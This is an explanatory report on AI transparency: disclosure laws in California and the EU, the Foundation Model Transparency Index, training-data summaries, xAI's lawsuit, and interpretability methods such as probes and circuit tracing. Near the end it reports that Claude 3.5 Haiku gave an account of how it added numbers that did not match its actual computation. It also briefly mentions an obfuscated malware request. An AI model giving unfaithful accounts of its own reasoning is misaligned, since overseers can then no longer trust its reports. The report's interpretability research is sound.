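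A developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the nature of what it removed and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is sensible because readers can at least see that something is missing. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

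The phrase "substantially modified" leaves room for judgement. Nelson Mullins advises developers to define it in an internal policy that covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural changes. A company that defines the phrase narrowly will publish fewer reports, which matters because developers now update their models often.

ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's summary, notes that large developers can meet their additional disclosure duties in California with a system card or model card. A leading laboratory can therefore keep publishing system cards instead of writing a separate document for the state, as long as each card covers the items on California's list.

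### What leading laboratories put in their public reports

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the most detailed comparison of developers' disclosures. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using one flagship model per company, chosen as of May 2025. Of the indicators, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards.

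IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history. Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses, followed with 72 and 66. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The scores of the best-known laboratories fell in the middle, and their disclosures were very uneven:

| Share of indicators met | IBM Granite 3.3 | Anthropic Claude 4 | OpenAI o3 | Google Gemini 2.5 | Average of 13 |
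|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How the developer acquired data** | 100% | 25% | 8% | 33% | 31% |
| **Size and make-up of the data** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| **Compute and energy** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 26% |
| **Basic facts about the model** | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| **Capabilities** | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| **Risks** | 100% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 32% |
| **Safeguards added in post-training** | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 37% |
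| **Release process** | 100% | 75% | 63% | 88% | 69% |

Anthropic and OpenAI published much more than the average company about risks and safeguards, but almost nothing about what went into their models. Many developers publish a model card or technical report, which may describe how the model behaved in their tests, but researchers found that these documents generally leave out essential details such as the model's size and architecture.

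System cards can also become less informative from one model to the next. In GPT-4's card, OpenAI described how it enforced its usage rules with automated classifiers, human reviewers, warnings, suspensions and bans. The researchers found that o3's card contained much less detail about enforcement, and they quote only a line about the model refusing to use its image tool when a request may break the rules. OpenAI has expanded its reporting on other topics. It published an addendum to GPT-5's system card on sensitive conversations, and the researchers credit the company with disclosing significantly more than Anthropic about effects on mental health.

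Companies publish what their models can do far more often than what might go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks.

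### Reading the best-scoring report

IBM's answers show what a full public report looks like, and how much a high score can still leave out. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* reproduces them with the scorers' comments. (CRFM is Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which helps run the index.)

After training data, the report covers computing. IBM estimates that the final training run for Granite 3.0 8B took 5.66 × 10^23 operations, based on 832,102 chip-hours multiplied by the measured speed of its chips. The 6ND formula, with eight billion parameters (N) and 12 trillion tokens (D), gives 5.76 × 10^23, which is within 2% of IBM's estimate. The energy figure of 757 megawatt-hours also follows from the inputs IBM gives.

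IBM reports that training took 120 days on 768 chips, but the 832,102 chip-hours it reports would take only 45 days on that many chips. Interruptions or a different way of counting days might explain the gap. Outsiders can spot the discrepancy only because IBM published all three numbers. The scorers still awarded the points for hardware and duration, since they were scoring whether IBM had disclosed the figures.

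The section on capabilities has the same faults as the weak entry above. IBM lists benchmark scores such as 8.12 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, without saying how many questions it used, how many attempts the model had or how uncertain the result is. AIME 2024 had 30 questions, so a score of 8% has a standard error of about five percentage points and the second decimal place is meaningless. IBM also lists a score of 8.15 on AttaQ, a set of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, but elsewhere it reports AttaQ results between 0.81 and 0.87. The entry still earned its point, and IBM earned another for reproducibility because the benchmarks and the software for running them are public.

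IBM then names seven risks, from explicit content to leaks of personal information, and gives an AttaQ score for each. These scores are for Granite 3.0, while the index's flagship model was Granite 3.3. IBM will not release a model that averages below 0.8 across the seven categories. A model could still pass with a bad failure in one category, for example by scoring 0.9 in six categories and 0.2 in the seventh.

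IBM discloses in its report that it paid two security firms to attack some of its models before release. It also gave two public leaderboards early access, and discloses that it could see the results before deciding whether to publish them. Readers can therefore take into account that the published rankings may be the flattering ones.

When asked about the effect of its safeguards, IBM answered that it does not measure risk before applying them. The scorers gave it the point because the rules accept an explanation of why a company does not do something. Yet the index's main paper counts IBM among three companies that publish evaluations of how well their safeguards work. Anyone using the scores should read the underlying answers, because a company can earn a point by reporting a measurement, by explaining why it does not do something, or by saying that its contract forbids disclosure.

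### Overlap between training and test data

IBM lost a point on train-test overlap, as did every other company. If a benchmark's questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and a high score is then weak evidence of its ability. Developers can check by searching the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. In the index's sample answer, the overlap is 1.6% for one benchmark and 9% for another.

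The indicator requires a company to report the overlap for every capability test whose results it publishes, so a company that reported it for nine tests out of ten would still score zero. But IBM had not measured the overlap at all for Granite 3, and promised a figure for Granite 4. The finding weakens almost every capability claim in the industry, because only the developer has the data needed to check for overlap.

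### How much did transparency fall?

Some of the fall in the average score, from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, is real, but the headline number exaggerates it.

Most of the fall in the average score comes from a change in which companies were scored. Among the nine companies in both editions, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. AI21 Labs lost fewer than ten, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The average for these nine therefore fell by only five or six points. The four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, averaged 21.5, which lowered the overall average.

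The questions changed too. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while the researchers adapted 36 from earlier ones and wrote 55 new ones. They also made the requirements stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point with a vague list of abilities such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to name the abilities it had specifically trained for.

Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into reporting. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. The self-written reports scored about twice as high, largely because companies used them to release information that outsiders could not have found. Companies could also respond to their draft scores, and the average rose by nearly ten points while they did so. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

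The best evidence of a real decline is information that companies stopped publishing. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta stopped disclosing how many chips it used and gave only the type of chip and the total hours. None of these changes depends on the choice of companies or the wording of a new indicator.

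The December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index is the latest listed on Stanford CRFM's page. The researchers expect the EU's rule on training-data summaries to raise scores in 2026, and they aligned their indicators with the EU's template for those summaries. The index and the EU's model documentation form are not fully independent views of what developers should disclose, because Rishi Bommasani helps lead the index and vice-chaired the group that wrote the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice.

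### Reporting what happens after release

A report written at launch can't cover what people later do with the model. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (AIhub, 2026) describes Partnership on AI's 2026 review of this gap. In the review, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya assessed how far 13 developers had improved between 2025 and 2026 in four areas: sharing usage information, supporting research on effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback.

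The leading companies made significant progress on usage information and moderate progress on the rest. Other companies made only limited progress on incidents and violations. Partnership on AI rates their progress on usage information as "limited" in one table of its summary and "moderate" in another. These ratings describe improvement, so a company could be rated "significant" and still publish little.

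Incident reports are hard to interpret without usage information. A developer that reports 500 harmful conversations might have a serious problem or a very rare one, depending on whether it handled a million conversations or ten billion. According to Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, useful figures include use by country, sector and purpose, total chat time, and the products that others have built on the model. The 2026 review found that companies hosting their own services can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy. Anthropic has published an analysis of a million consumer conversations. But the index found no company that gave detailed statistics on the amount of use.

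Companies publish incomplete information about harm. They report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. They voluntarily disclose some security incidents but often overlook broader harms to users and society. They also put more effort into collecting feedback on security than on broader safety problems. For example, the parent of a teenager who received dangerous advice from a chatbot may not know where to report it, although a researcher who found a way to steal data through the chatbot probably would.

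Developers have warned about risks to entry-level jobs, but they have published no research on the abuse of workers or the sourcing of labour, which are risks in their own supply chains. Environmental figures are hard to compare because each company calculates them differently. Reporting on open-weight models is also difficult because their developers can't see most of the use, and Partnership on AI found that guidance on reporting these models' effects is hard to put into practice.

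### Does disclosure help rivals and attackers?

Companies' main reason for withholding information is that competitors or criminals could use it. Google gave the index the most specific version of this argument, saying that competitors could work out its methods from exact compute and parameter figures combined with a description of the architecture and training data. It added that attackers could use such details to reverse-engineer the model, and that describing data sources could help someone poison them with harmful material.

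IBM and Writer, which both scored highly, disclose their training compute, energy use and costs, showing that a company can publish this information and stay in business. IBM puts the cost of Granite 3 8B at $10 million, of which only $2 million went on the final pretraining run. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* describes transparency as a guiding principle from the outset. Transparency is also good marketing, since business customers take on some of the risk of the models they build with.

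But IBM is an imperfect test of the objection. It trained Granite 3.0 8B with about one-eighteenth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and it gives the weights away. IBM had fewer secrets to protect than OpenAI or Google, whose rivals would pay a great deal to know how they train their best models. The worry about rivals seems reasonable for a frontier model's exact compute, architecture and mix of training data.

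Security is a weaker reason for withholding information than it first appears. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed to the index how they protect their models' weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, even though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. A general description of access controls does not help a thief much. Publishing every test prompt is riskier, because prompts about weapons could be dangerous in themselves, and any public test may end up in the training data of later models, which would make their scores on it less reliable.

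Neither argument explains the most damaging omissions. A competitor learns almost nothing from the number of prompts in a safety test, the width of a confidence interval or the share of conversations in which a safeguard failed. The index's researchers suggest that companies may also keep quiet about risks because publishing failures could increase their liability and invite lawsuits. That explanation seems more convincing. But silence carries a legal risk too. The eight states suing OpenAI allege that it failed to disclose known dangers.

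A developer with a real secret can use methods already in the law. It can give regulators the exact figure and the public a rounded one, or redact a passage and describe what it removed. It should also justify each omission separately. Anthropic gave the index the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 indicators, which left outsiders nothing to assess, while Google gave reasons specific enough to dispute.

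## Disclosing what the model was trained on

Disclosing training data causes more conflict than any other disclosure a developer might make, because so many people have a stake in the data. Authors and publishers want to know whether a company copied their work, so they can ask for payment or sue. People whose photographs or old forum posts are online have an interest under privacy law. Researchers need to know whether test questions were in the data, which would make the model's scores unreliable. A collection scraped from the web can also include illegal material that nobody meant to gather. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that two AI policy organisations and a group of researchers raised these problems in an American appeals court in July 2026, arguing that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information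 about its data.

Developers reply that what makes one model better than another is largely their choice of data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, argues that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The conflict is hard to avoid because a list of sources that helps a newspaper's lawyers would also help a rival. The Foundation Model Transparency Index found that developers mostly chose secrecy when disclosure was voluntary. The EU and California now require some disclosure.

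### The EU's template

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for the public summary of training data that the AI Act requires. The summary covers data from every stage of training, whether or not it is under copyright. It excludes documents that a model retrieves while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on them.

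**Types and amounts of data.** For text, images, audio and video, the developer ticks one of three size bands. The text bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. These are too wide to be much use: Maynard, who collects the summaries in a dataset, compared 11 models and found six in the top band and five in the middle. Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were in the same band as an open model with only three billion parameters. The developer also describes the kinds of content, the languages and the latest date of collection, but not the exact mix of sources, so a reader can't tell whether a model trained mainly on scientific papers or on social media comments.

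**Ready-made datasets.** The developer must name and link to each "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the total size of the public datasets used for that type of content. At most 33 text datasets can exceed that threshold, and a developer that used 40 of equal size would not have to name any. For data licensed from rights holders, the developer discloses only that it has licences and which types of content they cover. It names other private datasets only if their use is already publicly known or the developer chooses to disclose it.

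A developer that scraped data from the web must name its crawlers (programs that visit and copy web pages), say when they collected data, and describe how they handle paywalls and websites' requests not to be crawled. It must also name the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized firms must name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If a large company and a small firm each scraped 20 million domains, the large company would name two million and the small firm 1,000. A small firm that scraped 8,000 domains would name 400.

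**User data and synthetic data.** The developer states whether it trained on people's conversations with its models, or on data from its other services, such as email or a social network. If another model generated some of the training data, the developer names that model and links to its summary. If that model is not on the market, the developer may have to describe what it was trained on. Otherwise, a company could hide a data source by first passing it through a private model.

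**Copyright and illegal content.** EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, but rights holders can opt out of it, commonly through robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site crawlers should avoid. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for finding and respecting opt-outs. In the summary they must describe the measures they took, including the opt-outs honoured by whoever supplied their datasets. They do not have to publish the policy, but the Commission encourages them to publish a summary of it. A publisher can therefore learn which opt-out signals a developer says it respects, but not whether the developer respected that publisher's signals. The last part of the form covers the removal of illegal content, again in general terms.

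The summary is due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer that keeps training the model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form properly, but will not investigate whether a particular book or photograph was in the data.

### California's list

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers far more developers than the state's frontier-model law. It applies to generative systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, whether free or paid. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law has no threshold for company size and no general exemption for open weights. The law exempts security tools, systems for operating aircraft, and systems made only for federal defence use.

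The law requires a "high-level summary" that addresses twelve items, all of which appear in the right-hand column below.

| | EU template | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sources** | Large public datasets, most-scraped domains, general description of the rest | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| **Content and purpose** | Kinds of content, languages | Types of data points; how the datasets serve the system's purpose |
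| **Amount** | One of three bands for each type of content | Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers |
| **Intellectual property** | Measures to respect opt-outs | Whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent |
| **Licensing** | Whether the developer has licences, and for which types of content | Whether it bought or licensed the datasets |
| **People's data** | Whether it trained on user data, and from which services | Whether there is personal information; whether there is aggregate consumer information |
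| **Processing** | Measures to remove illegal content | Any cleaning or modification, and the reason for it |
| **Dates** | Period of crawling, latest date of collection | Period of collection; date of first use |
| **Synthetic data** | Which models generated it | Whether the developer used it |

A developer can answer several of California's disclosure items in one word. Almost any large collection of web pages contains copyrighted text, so a novelist can't learn from a "yes" under intellectual property whether their own novels were used. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticizes the law for requiring precision about trivial matters, such as the date a dataset was first used, while leaving out abuse imagery, information about biological weapons and overlap with benchmarks. The criticism seems fair. The statute's definition of training, reproduced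 in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, includes testing, yet developers do not have to report whether their test questions were also in the data the model learned from.

AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. An analysis for the state Assembly identified California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely way to enforce it.

### xAI's challenge to the California law

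xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a brief summary that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets. PPC Land (2026) sets out the company's three claims. xAI argues that forcing it to reveal trade secrets takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids, and that forcing it to publish information about its data violates its freedom of speech under the First Amendment. It also calls the law unconstitutionally vague, because the statute does not define "dataset" and the list of items is open-ended.

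On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continues. He agreed that the company was entitled to sue, since it did not want to disclose more and the state had not ruled out action against it. But he found the trade-secret claim too abstract because xAI had argued that differences between companies' datasets matter to competition without alleging that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. On the vagueness claim, he pointed out that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint with no apparent difficulty.

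The free-speech claim came closest to succeeding. Courts usually apply "strict scrutiny" when a law compels a company to speak to the public, and few laws survive it. Bernal instead treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. The state then only has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. In the extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal rejects the idea that no consumer could use the information. He also writes that later evidence might show that the summaries have limited use, and that xAI has "a distinct possibility" of winning on this point.

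xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November 2026. As of 28 November, according to Popular AI, it had not published a decision. The appeal concerns only temporary relief. Bernal has paused the main case in the meantime, and the law remains in force. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute, a free-speech organisation, supports the law and argues for a relaxed standard of review. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their disclosures and did not sue.

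At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The law is weak on this point because its open-ended list of required disclosures sets a minimum but no maximum. xAI's trade-secret argument looks weaker. California's lawyers say the company still has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

### What developers have published

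The EU's rule had little effect at first. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the rule began to apply, and Google launched Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that both companies' model cards described the training data only very briefly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports an exhaustive search that had found five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer.

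By 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission could first impose fines, the count was 39. It has since reached 80, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that grew out of the same research. The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it can't find one. Some of the increase comes from new models, but the prospect of fines probably explains much of it.

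The lab grades each summary for transparency, which covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and for usefulness, which covers how easily the intended readers can find and understand it. Smaller developers and public projects, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, get most of the best grades. Every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic gets a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. IBM did very well on data in the Transparency Index, yet four of its models are on the lab's list of models with missing summaries, and none is among the published summaries. The list is preliminary, but a company can evidently be open about its data without completing the official form.

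The large developers all tell rights holders very little. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the form explicitly requires this. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the lab found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. OpenAI's separate California disclosure covers all its systems together and names only broad groups of data, such as public material, data from partners and information from users.

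How much a researcher can learn depends on the developer. Anthropic publishes separate summaries for models in the same family, and the lab found important differences between them. Google describes whole families in one document. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model, and that the types and quantities of data it lists also apply to all later releases of Astra. Most developers disclose that they used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but not which version. Each version contains pages collected at a particular time, so a researcher who knew the version could search the same pages for benchmark questions.

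A parent would probably want to know whether a company trains on children's conversations and whether it removed abuse imagery from its data. The EU form shows whether a developer used conversations at all, but neither law requires a separate answer for children. OpenAI's California disclosure at least confirms that information from users is one of its sources. The lab found that xAI mentioned no measures against abuse imagery in its summary for Grok. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content, which leaves unclear whether it did.

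### Finding out whether a site was used

Suppose the owner of a small website about growing fruit trees wants to know whether a large developer trained a model on the site, and the developer has published the full list of domains that the EU requires.

If the site's domain is on the list, the developer scraped that domain and used at least some of its content, but the list doesn't show which pages. If the site is a blog hosted at an address such as fruit.example.com, the list will show only example.com, so the owner can't tell whether the developer took that blog or other people's blogs on the same host.

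If a website's domain is missing from the list, its owner learns almost nothing about whether the developer used the site's content. The list leaves out 90% of the scraped domains, and a small site is likely to be among them. It also covers only what the developer or its contractors scraped. Pages that came through Common Crawl belong in the section on public datasets, where the developer names the dataset but not the sites in it. The site's articles may also have reached the developer through a private data supplier or another website that reposted them.

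A major newspaper can infer more from being absent from the list. Its site has so much text that it would almost certainly be in the top 10% if the developer had scraped all of it, so its absence from a complete and honest list suggests that the developer didn't. But even a major newspaper can't rule out that the developer got its text from Common Crawl.

The owner of the fruit site can look for other evidence. Common Crawl's archive is public, so if the developer states which version it used, the owner can check whether the pages are there. Even if they are, the developer might have filtered them out before training. The site's server logs may also show visits from the developer's crawler, if the developer has published the crawler's name. The lab found that Mistral, among others, had not. A visit does not prove training either. Anthropic, for example, uses three separate robots to gather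 data for model development, search the web and fetch pages at a user's request. An owner who follows Anthropic's instructions for blocking these robots can keep pages out of future training data, but cannot remove them from a model that has already trained on them.

A rights holder's last option is to ask the developer. The European Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped and used content from a domain that is not on the list, but compliance is voluntary. An answer would be more useful to a small site than the list, and the Commission should have made it compulsory to give one.

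### Which gaps are unavoidable

Some information about sources gets lost. Developers remove duplicates because repeated text wastes computing power and encourages memorisation. If 30 websites carry the same article, the developer may keep only one copy and its web address, so the record may omit the author's own site. Developers also combine datasets that other people built from older datasets, and these may no longer include the original addresses. Training then mixes the influence of all these documents into the same weights, which contain no index of sources.

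Synthetic data makes tracing even harder. A model trained on thousands of pages about fruit trees can generate a new page that copies none of them and has no web address. Naming the model that generated it only refers the reader to that model's training data summary, which may name another model.

A developer can prevent some of this loss by recording every address before it removes duplicates, though it must then store and maintain a very large file. Many gaps in the current summaries have no such technical justification. A company knows what its crawlers are called, and it can rank the domains they visited by counting the text it collected from each. It should also know which version of Common Crawl it downloaded. For models released before August 2025, the Commission lets developers omit information that they no longer have or could recover only with disproportionate effort, but they must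 identify and justify each gap.

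## Explaining an output from the model's internal workings

Even a complete record of the training data would not explain why a model gave a particular reply. Suppose a chatbot gives a distressed teenager dangerous advice, and the company behind it wants to know why. The company can rerun the conversation, record every number the model computes, and change any of them to see what happens, but the numbers have no labels to show what they represent.

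Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers know the exact arithmetic of a trained network, but not why it produces the behaviour they see. Part of the difficulty is scale, since a model with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations for each token, or about 60 trillion for a 300-token reply. Language models also develop their own strategies during training, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) points out, so nobody has a specification to compare those strategies with.

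Concepts also don't correspond one-to-one with the network's parts. Each unit, or neuron, produces a number called an activation, which depends on the text so far. Researchers studying an early image-recognition model found a neuron with high activations for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. If this is right, a network can't be understood one neuron at a time. Some researchers now dispute this explanation, but it shaped most of the methods in use.

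### Input attribution

The simplest methods explain an output without examining the model's internals. One of them, input attribution, measures how much each part of the prompt contributed to the answer. A tester deletes a word, runs the model again and records how far the answer's probability falls.

Suppose that a company uses a model to judge whether a message suggests that its writer is in danger. These figures are invented:

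| Message | Probability of "yes" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| I feel hopeless and worthless tonight | 0.90 | – |
| Without "tonight" | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Without "hopeless" | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Without "worthless" | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Without "hopeless" and "worthless" | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Either "hopeless" or "worthless" is enough to produce a "yes", so deleting one word at a time makes it seem that no word matters much. The effect appears only when the tester deletes both.

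The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging over the orders in which the tester could delete the words. Deleting "hopeless" lowers the score by 0.05 if "worthless" is still there and by 0.64 if "worthless" is already gone, an average of 0.345. The same calculation for "worthless" gives 0.355, and the two averages add up to 0.70. The method takes a lot of computation for longer messages because the number of word combinations doubles with each extra word. A message of 20 words has more than a million, so in practice testers sample some of them or use faster approximations.

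Deleting words also produces sentences that nobody would write, such as "I feel and worthless tonight", so the model may be reacting to the broken grammar. Even a perfect attribution shows only which words mattered, not what the model did with them.

A more basic worry is that a method can produce a convincing explanation when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found activity in the fish's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues point to similar results in AI, where input attribution and all the main methods for examining a model's internals can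 give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A developer can guard against this by running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model. If the copy yields an equally good explanation, the original explanation is not evidence of how the model works.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations instead of its text. To build one for harmful requests, a developer might collect 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, run the model on each, and record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, x. It then fits a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, in the formula

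p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

so that p is close to 1 for the harmful prompts and close to 0 for the harmless ones. Here w·x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The developer tests the probe on prompts that it did not use for fitting.

Probes need little computation, since each check takes little more than one weighted sum. They can also help narrow down the cause of a failure. If a probe for the user's age indicates that the model's activations contained good evidence that the user was 14, but the model replied as it would to an adult, the fault probably lies in how the model used that evidence.

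An explanation based on a probe is only probable, because a probe can show that information is present in the model without showing that the model used it. A probe also needs labelled examples, so it can detect only what somebody has thought to look for.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to find concepts without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept a person can recognise.

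The autoencoder takes a list of activations, x, and computes a much longer list of feature strengths, f:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features:

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The rest is a penalty on active features, and researchers choose its weight, λ. They also fix the length of each feature's output vector in W₂, since training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making every f smaller and W₂ larger.

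Suppose one solution has a reconstruction error of 0.10 and uses 20 features, while another has an error of 0.30 and uses five, and every feature has a strength of 1. With λ = 0.02, the losses are 0.50 and 0.40, so training favours the solution with five features. With λ = 0.005, the losses are 0.20 and 0.325, so training favours the one with 20. The number of concepts an activation seems to contain therefore depends partly on the value of λ that the researchers chose.

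After training, researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. If these are all about Texas, they call it a "Texas" feature.

### Circuit tracing

Features show which concepts are active, but not how one concept leads to another. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing these links. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

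A language model consists mainly of attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. The researchers train a replacement for the MLPs called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLPs' output instead of copying its own input. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features.

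To study one prompt, the researchers copy the original model's attention patterns into the replacement model. They also add a correction at each layer so that the replacement's numbers match the original's exactly. These corrections, called "error nodes", represent whatever the features don't capture.

The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The strength of a link is the activation of the feature at its start multiplied by a connection weight. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, so the graph fully accounts for the replacement model's arithmetic on that prompt.

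The full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. A pruning program typically removes about nine in ten nodes, which reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth. Researchers then group the remaining features by hand.

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to activate "say Austin". The graph also links Dallas directly to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

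Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers had to test this account on the original. They swapped the "Texas" features for the "California" features that were active in a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku's answer changed to Sacramento. This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised the pair "Dallas, Austin" would be unlikely to name the capital of California.

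### How much did tracing explain?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are the successes, and they say that even these cover only a small fraction of what the model did.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7% and averaged 235 active features per token. The researchers also tested a smaller, 18-layer model by running its replacement without corrections. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones. In one sample graph for this model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back through features to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes.

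According to Anthropic, reading a graph takes a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Each graph also explains only one output token. At three hours per graph, explaining a 300-token reply would take 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work.

Some failures matter more than these averages suggest. The method copies the model's attention patterns, so it can't explain why the model moved information from one place to another. For example, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to an active feature for text following "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

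In another test, the researchers gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software with the letters scrambled, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder is least accurate on unusual prompts, such as those attackers write.

The labels can be wrong too. The researchers found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature. Each feature they found was active for only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders had narrower features.

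Still, the graphs predicted much of what happened when Ameisen and colleagues switched features off in the original model. The effects on other features correlated with the predictions at 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The predictions were reasonably accurate one layer later but got much worse over many layers. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Haiku because its weights are private, but Anthropic has released software for tracing popular open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

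### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The best-known result concerns how Haiku adds 36 and 59, which it does using parallel paths. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another works out the last digit from a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The graph did not show this method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately. A model's explanation of itself may therefore describe well how people do the task but not how the model does it, which is a reason to be careful with its written reasoning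 too.

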